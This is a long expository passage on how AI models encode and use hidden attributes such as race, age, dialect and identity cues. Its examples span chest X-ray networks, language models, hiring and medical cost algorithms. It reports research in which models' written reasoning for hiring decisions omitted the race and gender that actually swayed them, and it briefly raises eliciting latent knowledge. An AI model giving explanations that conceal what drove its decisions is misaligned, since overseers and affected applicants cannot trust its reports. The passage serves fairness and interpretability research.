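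Gichoya and colleagues state that their study did not establish any new racial disparity in how well models perform. Earlier work had found disparities, however, and they infer from the combination that models "appear to make use of this capability". That inference joins three separate claims:

- The image reveals race, so a network trained to recognise race can do so.
- A network trained to detect disease encodes race, meaning that someone could recover race from its internal features.
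- The disease network's output depends on race.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The first is only about the image and would be true even if nobody had trained a disease detector.

### Why encoding doesn't prove use

To test whether a trained disease detection network encodes race, researchers usually replace its last layer, which turns the internal features into a prediction, and train the new layer to predict race while keeping the rest of the network fixed. If the new layer can predict race, the features contain information about race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that the features must contain this information for the network to use race, but that its presence does not prove the network uses it.

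A little algebra shows why. Let s be a signal of disease and r a signal of race, unrelated to each other, and suppose the network's last two features are

f = (s + r)/2 and g = (s − r)/2.

If the disease score is f + g, it equals s and contains no information about race. A new last layer can recover race perfectly by computing f − g, which equals r.

A difference in error rates between racial groups doesn't prove that a model uses race, because the groups in a test set may differ in other ways. Glocker and colleagues used Stanford's CheXpert collection to examine a network that flags X-rays with no sign of disease. With the cut-off set so that the network wrongly cleared 20% of all patients who had a finding, it wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients who had one. That rate fell to 20% when they resampled the test images so that the racial groups had matching ages and disease rates. A gap in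 detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, remained. The network detected 77% of cases in White patients and 71% in Black patients before resampling, and 78% and 72% afterwards.

They also trained networks to recognise race and sex alongside disease, which makes the features more likely to encode both. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the AUC for effusion barely changed, but the gap in detection between White and Black patients grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. On CheXpert, the gap grew only from 6 to 8 points. This suggests that stronger encoding can change how a network performs on different groups, although one comparison per data set is weak evidence.

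### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this idea into a systematic test. They gave the disease network a second output that predicts an attribute such as age, and varied how training on that output shaped the shared features. A positive setting pushes the features to encode age, and a negative one pushes them to discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, producing 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees. They then checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning that their error rates changed more with patients' ages.

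For pleural effusion, encoding of age was weakly correlated with unfairness, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The sign is reversed here because the paper measures encoding by the error in guessing age. The researchers then removed some training images to make age a better predictor of the disease, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed images so that patients with and without effusion had similar ages, they found no significant correlation.

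Networks trained on these two altered data sets could encode age equally well and still behave very differently, so an auditor who measured only the encoding would have missed the difference. Among networks where a patient's age could be predicted from the features to within about nine years on average, performance varied by 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

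The method also detected a shortcut through race in networks for diagnosing an enlarged heart, and some of the alternative networks were fairer without being less accurate. In a network for skin conditions, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut through age probably did not explain why it missed more acne in older patients. They suggest other causes, such as too few examples of how a condition looks in some groups. It would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive, because its correlation of 0.18 was close to the 0.22 for effusion, although only the effusion correlation passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

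Shortcut testing examines a way of training networks, not a particular finished network, and it doesn't measure the size of a shortcut's effect. It also requires records of the attribute, so it can't find a hidden cause that nobody recorded.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using four diagnostic tasks and several training methods. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples they highlight. Training methods designed to remove the networks' dependence on this information closed many of these gaps on new images from MIMIC-CXR, with little loss of accuracy.

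The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness on MIMIC-CXR with its fairness on X-rays from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was negative in five, so the networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the other X-rays. It was positive but weak in three more. But accuracy carried over consistently.

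An unchanged network can become unfair when it is used at a new hospital. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared almost equal shares of sick men and sick women in that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which came from a hospital with different patients, equipment and disease rates, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer with data from only one hospital can choose the network that is fairest on that data or the one that encodes the least demographic information. In tests across 42 combinations of outside data, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least led to smaller fairness gaps on the outside data, on average. Encoding therefore has some value as a warning sign, even though it doesn't prove that the network uses the information.

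### Large multi-purpose models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on a broad collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. Two papers examined the demographic information that these models' features encode. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared a foundation model with a network trained only on CheXpert, and found that the foundation model's features differed more between men and women and between racial groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a simple classifier using a foundation model's features identified patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays more accurately than three experienced radiologists.

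Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also tried to measure how much classifiers use patient attributes. They used six models that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR to extract features from 230,697 of its images. For each of 24 attributes, they removed the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained a classifier on the rest, and recorded how far its AUC fell for ten findings.

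| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Average loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features encoded sex most strongly, but removing it barely reduced performance. The drop from removing an attribute depended much more on how closely the attribute was associated with the finding in the hospital's records than on how strongly it was encoded. That association explained about half the variation in the drops. Four of the six models had been trained only on everyday images, yet race could be predicted from the features of all six, with AUCs of at least 0.71. A network can therefore encode race in X-rays without being trained to diagnose anything.

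Removing race also reduced performance far less than the gaps between racial groups might suggest. Across nine models, the AUC differed between groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the drop from removing race. Kim and colleagues found that these gaps instead corresponded to differences in how common each finding was in each group.

Many of the predictions may still depend on race. Because the classifier was retrained after each removal, the loss is close to a value of information, and an attribute with no value of information can still affect many predictions, as race did in the grade example. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible network could still recover race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. With a stronger, nonlinear removal method, five of the attributes stayed in the same order, and removing race or sex still caused the smallest losses.

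The apparent conflict with the 2024 results may come from differences in study design. Yang and colleagues trained entire networks to detect disease, which can build a shortcut into the features, whereas Kim and colleagues left the features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The data used by Kim and colleagues also came from a single hospital. No other public collection of chest X-rays links the images to records of patients' other illnesses, so researchers can't yet use public data to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

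## Language models and the unseen writer

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. It receives the text so far and usually no facts about the writer, whose background, beliefs and situation influence both that text and the words that follow.

```
Writer ────> Text so far ────> Predicted next word ────> Accuracy
  │               │                                         ^
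  │               v                                         │
  └─────────> Next word ────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The text so far also affects the next word directly, because the next word has to fit what came before it. Since the text is a requisite input and a directed path leads from the writer through the text to the prediction, the diagram allows a response incentive on any feature of the writer that shapes the text. Knowing the text doesn't block the direct path from the writer to the next word, so facts about the writer can also have value of information. The writer resembles gender in the CV example in both respects.

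### How a spelling can predict a sport

Suppose a blogger is about to name the game that Americans call soccer. There is a 70% chance that the blogger is American and a 30% chance that the blogger is British. American bloggers write "soccer" 95% of the time and "football" 5% of the time, while British bloggers write "football" 95% of the time. With no other clue, the probability of "football" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 32%.

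Now suppose the post has already mentioned the "colour" of the team's shirts, a spelling that 98% of the British bloggers and 2% of the American bloggers use. The probability that the writer is British rises from 30% to 0.294 / 0.308, or 95%, and the probability of "football" rises to 91%. The spelling helps predict the word only because it is evidence of the writer's nationality.

Developers usually score language models with cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The best achievable score here is 0.90 bits without the spelling, 0.36 bits with it, and 0.29 bits for a model that also knows the writer's country. The spelling alone therefore provides nearly 90% of the benefit of knowing the country. As with the CV model, training could produce a model that links "colour" directly to "football" without guessing the country.

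Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the general argument that a model predicting words can infer and represent properties of the text's likely writer, and that these representations can then influence what the model writes. The argument is based on what accurate prediction rewards, and experiments have tested two parts of it: whether knowing the writer helps prediction, and whether models can infer facts about the writer.

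Information about the writer helps a model predict text. Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020), giving a model four demographic facts about each author lowered perplexity from about 126 to 109, although a simpler way of supplying the same facts brought no gain. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017), labels describing a text's style brought a smaller gain, lowering perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024), further training on one author's work reduced perplexity on that author's other texts by 7.0% on average, and by 13.6% for an 18th-century writer. Some of that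 gain may come from an author's favourite subjects. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters also did better on several tasks other than word prediction when they received the author's earlier writing.

Models can also work out some of these facts themselves. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5 could infer authors' gender, education and ethnicity quite well from their writing. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models can now identify a text's author, whether human or AI, from that text alone. Asking a model directly can be misleading, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models were bad at judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, and different models erred in different directions. It also argues that later training changes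 how a model reads out what it represents. So a wrong answer about the writer doesn't prove that clues about the writer had no effect on the model's predictions.

### Answering a user who writes in dialect

In a chat, the user writes the text so far and the model writes the reply, so the two no longer share a writer. Predicting ordinary text still gives a model an incentive to track who is asking, because people answer a child differently from a colleague. But developers then train the model further on example dialogues and human ratings of its answers, which changes the score and therefore the diagram. The argument from next-word prediction therefore explains how a dependence on the writer could arise, but doesn't establish that it survives in the finished assistant.

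These models do more than match the writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on text in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room", and all six favoured the standard form across the whole test. A predictor that only matched the writer would favour the dialect form. The dialect may be too rare in the training text, or later training may have made the models favour standard English.

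Dialect can also change what a model predicts *about* a person. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Without mentioning race, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, plus a set of unmatched tweets. In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When choosing between death and life imprisonment for murderers, the models chose death for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

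These models are now old, and no court works this way. The experiment also involves a second unseen writer, the person describing the speaker. An accurate continuation of a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" therefore reflects the attitudes of people who write such descriptions. Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of the dialect.

Training on human ratings seemed to make models' associations with African Americans more positive, but not their associations with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training. They scored the adjectives each model associated with a group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt only quoted the dialect, the change from −1.15 to −1.03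 was not significant. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of human ratings.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three later models, using the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. When both versions appeared in one prompt, the gaps generally grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half. This matters for recruiters because they usually compare candidates. Naming the dialect in side-by-side comparisons widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's small GPT model.

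### Film recommendations and indirect cues

Researchers use the term implicit personalisation for a model adapting its answers to an identity that the user never stated. A user's beliefs can trigger it, as can demographics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked about other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican-leaning user, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic-leaning user. The study used only three accounts and eight questions.

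In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) ran a larger experiment and examined the models' internals. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. In the cued versions, each of the user's five messages contained an indirect sign of identity, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or a question about playground games. The neutral versions covered the same topics without those signs. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

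The nine conditions were Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Yan and colleagues measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral version, and how many more of the films GPT-4o associated with the cued group. A human labelled a sample of the films and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them for race but only 63% for age.

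Black cues and child cues shifted the recommendations on all five models, while White cues had no significant effect on any. The other results varied by model, and the number of conditions with a shift ranged from four on Qwen3-8B to seven on Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. A condition counted if either measure was significant at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of tests, so a few of the less consistent shifts could be due to chance.

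The team looked for an internal counterpart by comparing activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. They copied the activation from a cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, to find the layers where this brought the next-word probabilities closest to the cued ones. In the ten most influential layers, they measured how much the cued and neutral activations differed. Pairs of conversations with larger differences tended to show larger changes in the films. The correlation between the activation difference and the change in plots ranged across the models from 0.49 to 0.82 for Black cues and from 0.39 to 0.71 for child cues. The highest of about 80 correlations was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama. For White cues, the correlation with the change in plots never exceeded 0.34.

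A correlation like this doesn't show that the signal represents identity. A cued conversation that differs more from its neutral partner, for whatever reason, is likely to produce both a bigger internal difference and a bigger change in the list.

Yan and colleagues also tested conversations with two signs of one attribute and two of another. The films shifted by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the shifts each pair of signs produced alone, possibly because a list of five films has little room to shift in two directions at once. Both signals were still present inside the models. A weighted sum of the two separate activation differences reconstructed the combined difference with an average fit of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for one of them alone. Differences taken from another conversation gave a fit of only about 0.10.

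Occasionally one cue changed the effect of another. On Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the other cues suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man. Only 12 of the 405 interactions that the team tested remained significant after correction.

### Taking the signal out

If the internal difference causes the shift, removing it should reverse the shift. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for an attribute to get a single direction v, of length 1, and changed each activation h at a few layers to

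h′ = h − α(v · h)v

This multiplies the part of h that lies along v by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting α = 1 removes that part. The strongest setting, α = 5, reverses its direction and makes it four times as large.

In Qwen3-8B conversations with race and age cues, the strongest setting cut the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of a film per list. A random direction of the same size changed the share by only 0.1 points, so the effect depends on the particular direction and not just on disturbing the network.

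The team compared the intervention with telling the model to ignore demographics. On Qwen3-8B at α = 5, the intervention moved the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as far from the cued answer as the instruction did. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved them *towards* the cue, though the intervention also failed for one of the six targets. The comparison gives the intervention an advantage, because the researchers could increase its strength but not the instruction's. A strong enough disturbance would also change the films whether or not it returned them to the neutral answer. Still, other work supports the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that answer quality varied substantially across 18 identities even when models were told not to assume or use the user's identity.

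Removing one attribute without affecting another proved harder. Of 18 attempts, seven significantly reduced the films associated with the target attribute, and only three of those left the other attribute's films unchanged. The best result was on Mistral, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and changed race-associated films by 0.4. On Qwen3-8B, removing race also cut age-associated films by 10.4 points. The removals did little harm to general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 2.8 points.

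The removal experiments covered only film recommendations, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a classifier could still recover the attribute afterwards, so the intervention may hide the signal's effects without erasing the signal. They also point out that a child may be better off with films for children.

### Hiring decisions and the reasons given

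Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a higher-stakes decision, whether to interview a job applicant. They gave models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple set-up this instruction brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

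The gaps returned once the prompt resembled a real vacancy. Adding a description of Meta's culture from its careers page produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in the three commercial models. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12% and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from the company description made little difference.

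These gaps run in the opposite direction from those in the dialect experiments. The diagram allows the output to respond to a hidden attribute but doesn't determine which group will benefit. An auditor who looked only for harm to Black applicants would have missed these gaps.

Although race and gender influenced the models' decisions, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of either in the written reasoning, whether they searched by keyword or had GPT-4o read it. They then examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no mention in its reasoning there either. A recruiter reading the explanations would have seen only ordinary comments on the candidates' qualifications.

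Editing the activations worked better than instructions here too. For each attribute, the team shifted the relevant part of the activation to the midpoint between the two groups, which damaged some models less than setting it to zero. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The tests used 2025 models and simplified vacancies, mostly without detailed job descriptions.

A model can also pass a test of its decisions while retaining the signal. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names and found no bias in the decisions. The models still represented the difference internally, much as the X-ray networks could encode race without necessarily using it. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, decisions changed in one demographic direction but hardly at all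 in the other. Hostile prompts and light retraining could also exploit the hidden association.

### What else a cue carries

A name, a dialect or a mention of Kwanzaa conveys more than a user's group membership. Kwanzaa is also a topic, so a model asked for films after a conversation about it might reasonably suggest films on related subjects, whoever the user is. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a response to the topic from a response to the user's apparent identity.

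Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this objection in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-5.2, signalling race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. For each question, they recorded how much a cue changed the answer, and compared the patterns of change. The patterns depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Different cues for the same race produced patterns with a correlation of about 0.66, while the same kind of cue for Black and White users produced patterns with a correlation of 0.98.

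The choice of cue could reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. In 32% of cases, an audit with a single cue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than most cues did.

Many cues also said little about race as far as the models were concerned. When asked to guess the user's race from the prompts with Black cues, they answered "Black" in these shares of cases:

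| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. This result is consistent with the model responding to the wording itself, although such guesses are an imperfect guide to what a model represents. Reading difficulty, which the dialect lowers and earlier conversations raise, helped predict the answers in all nine combinations.

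White cues may have had no effect on film recommendations because some models already treat users as White by default. Llama and OLMo-2 guessed "White" for nearly every prompt without a cue, so a White cue could barely change their guesses, while a Black cue could change them a lot. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" for those prompts, so the explanation may not extend to every model.

Results from real conversations are similar. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, but a single conversation could change the advice by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic was the best predictor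 of the advice. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of job hunting lowered it. Except for gender and English proficiency, Kimi K2.6, a large open model, guessed users' attributes from these conversations no more accurately than if it had always chosen the most common group.

A hidden cause can affect a model's output even if the model makes no guess about it. Younger people in the data talked about job hunting more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary advice. Age influences the topic and the topic influences the advice, which is a directed path like the one from race through high school to the predicted grade. Researchers should hold the topic fixed if they want to know whether a model reacts to other signs of age, but not if they want to know whether young people get worse advice, because holding it fixed would hide part of the answer.

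Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, reporting each one separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue conveys. Translated tweets address differences in meaning but not in style. To address style, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their results, and concluded that neither could adequately do so.

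Another control is to remove the cue and see whether the behaviour stops. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech and found stereotyped responses to women and elderly speakers. Much of this behaviour persisted when the models received only a transcript. If the researchers had tested only recordings, they might have attributed to the voice a tendency that the underlying language model already had.

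The hiring study contains the best test of whether different cues act through a common signal. Karvonen and Marks removed names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college also conveys prestige and location, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. But the researchers had derived their correction from separate artificial examples that signalled race through names and similar markers, not colleges, and it also greatly reduced the college gap. Prestige or location alone would be unlikely to produce that result, so the colleges probably affected the models' choices at least partly through something the models associate with race.

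## When the training target has hidden causes of its own

Training scores a predictor against a recorded target, which is often only a proxy for what the designers care about. Hospitals want to know who is ill but record who received treatment, and courts want to know who will commit a crime but record who gets arrested. The predictor then has an incentive to predict anything that affects the record, even if it has no effect on the illness or the crime, just as the reviewers' bias in the CV example created an incentive to guess an applicant's gender.

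*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model whose useful predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. A patient also has to see a doctor before a stroke can enter their record, which may be why these signs helped predict recorded strokes.

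Researchers usually call the problem label bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) instead uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term, because a target can fail in several ways. For example, it may measure the right thing badly or record only one of several things people care about.

The diagram below shows a model that predicts medical costs in order to find patients who need help.

```
  ┌───────> Past claims ────> Predicted cost ──┐
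  │              ^                             │
  │              │                             v
Need       Access to care                   Accuracy
  │              │                             ^
  │              v                             │
  └───────> Future cost ───────────────────────┘
```

Need is the true quantity and future cost is the recorded target. They differ because of an unobserved cause, access to care, which includes anything that affects how much treatment a patient with a given illness gets, such as transport or trust in doctors. Need affects accuracy only through cost, so two patients with the same expected cost get the same prediction, even if one is mildly ill with good access and the other is seriously ill with poor access. Past claims are a requisite input, and a directed path leads from access through the claims to the prediction. The diagram therefore allows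 a response incentive on access, although the designers only wanted to know about need.

### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They choose the patients with commercial algorithms, which scored about 200 million people a year according to industry estimates in 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm that predicted a patient's total medical costs for the year from the previous year's insurance claims. The patient's race was not one of its inputs.

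The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score, including worse blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

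The two results are compatible because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other barriers to care, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They also simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

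To find out how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way, excluding race from the inputs, and changed only what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
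| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group still accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. A health system that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching to predicting chronic conditions.

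Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

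However, a count of chronic conditions includes only those that someone has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, so a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates their risk. Compared with the cases found by either a diagnosis or a blood test, the model's risk estimates were too low for every group, but more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The 84% reduction therefore applies to the gap in *recorded* illness, and the gap in actual illness may have been larger both before and after the change.

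### When extra information makes the prediction worse

The diabetes model underestimated risk even though it received each patient's race and ethnicity. As in the music example, supplying the attribute can only make the model's average prediction for each group match that group's average label, so the model reproduces any understatement in the labels.

Extra inputs can even do harm. Suppose that a patient's need and access are unrelated and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Access stays the same from year to year, and half of this year's need carries over to the next, plus unrelated noise that keeps the variance at 1. Each year's cost is need plus access. A model that receives both the past cost c and the access a can work out the past need, which is c − a. The best predictions for next year are then

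cost: (c − a)/2 + a = c/2 + a/2

need: (c − a)/2 = c/2 − a/2

Patients with good access to care tend to spend more the next year, so good access raises predicted cost. But it lowers predicted need, because between two patients with the same past costs, the one with better access must have been less ill.

When the developer trains the model on cost, adding access as an input raises the correlation between its predictions and future cost from 0.75 to 0.79, which looks like an improvement. But the correlation with future need falls from 0.35 to 0.22, so a programme that ranked patients by the new predictions would be worse at choosing those with the greatest need.

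Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version. Let Y be the true quantity, Y′ the recorded target, X the existing inputs and Z the extra one. If the best prediction of Y′ is linear in Z, and if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

then leaving Z out gives a squared error on the true quantity that is at least as low. If the record differs from the truth only by noise that is unrelated to the inputs, this can't happen, and more information never hurts.

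The main example is arrests. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore raises the score of the person who may be less likely to offend.

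Whether this happens depends on how neighbourhood and crime are related, which can't be determined from arrest data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from one US county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Including the neighbourhood made the predictions worse when people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and better when they offended sufficiently more. A developer has to argue for one assumption or the other, much as the university had to argue for the arrow from race to high school.

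They also returned to the health-care case and trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released because the real records were confidential. One model received 150 inputs, and the other received only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. So a developer who has only a poor target can sometimes get closer to the true quantity by withholding inputs that mostly help to predict the recorded one.

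This complicates the debate about whether medical algorithms should use race. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others, which reports that algorithms that predict the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right target but do so inaccurately for some groups. The guide recommends checking what an algorithm predicts before worrying about its inputs. If the target is right, including race may help a model predict need more accurately for everyone.

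### What later audits found

A model trained on the wrong target can still have no error on average. In November 2026, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues audited the synthetic health data again in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They converted the commercial cost score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions and the patients actually averaged 1.36, so the score would have passed an overall check.

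They then sorted patients into groups that were similar in the features that predict illness. One group, a third of the data, consisted mostly of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. The score underestimated the number of conditions these patients had by 0.78 on average and overestimated it for the four healthier groups. Overall, the score missed 0.65 more conditions per Black patient than per White patient, for two reasons. Black patients were more often in the sickest group (49% against 33%), where the score was too low regardless of race. Within that group, the score also missed 0.61 more conditions per Black patient than per White patient.

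Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simple models that differed only in their target. Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions narrowed the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving 0.13. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The model trained on conditions showed no detectable gap between women and men. These figures describe the synthetic data, not the original patients, but they agree with the 2019 result that most of the racial gap came from the target.

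Such audits are possible only because the data include a better measure of health to compare against. If the hospital had kept only bills, the cost model would have looked fair. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity can pick the least biased of the three targets using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. A small sample may be enough to choose between targets, if a good one has been recorded.

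### When an evaluator sets the target

Sometimes the only available training target is an evaluator's opinion. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers can train a capable system to report what it knows when they can't check its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study this problem in models that answer questions about something the evaluator can't observe.

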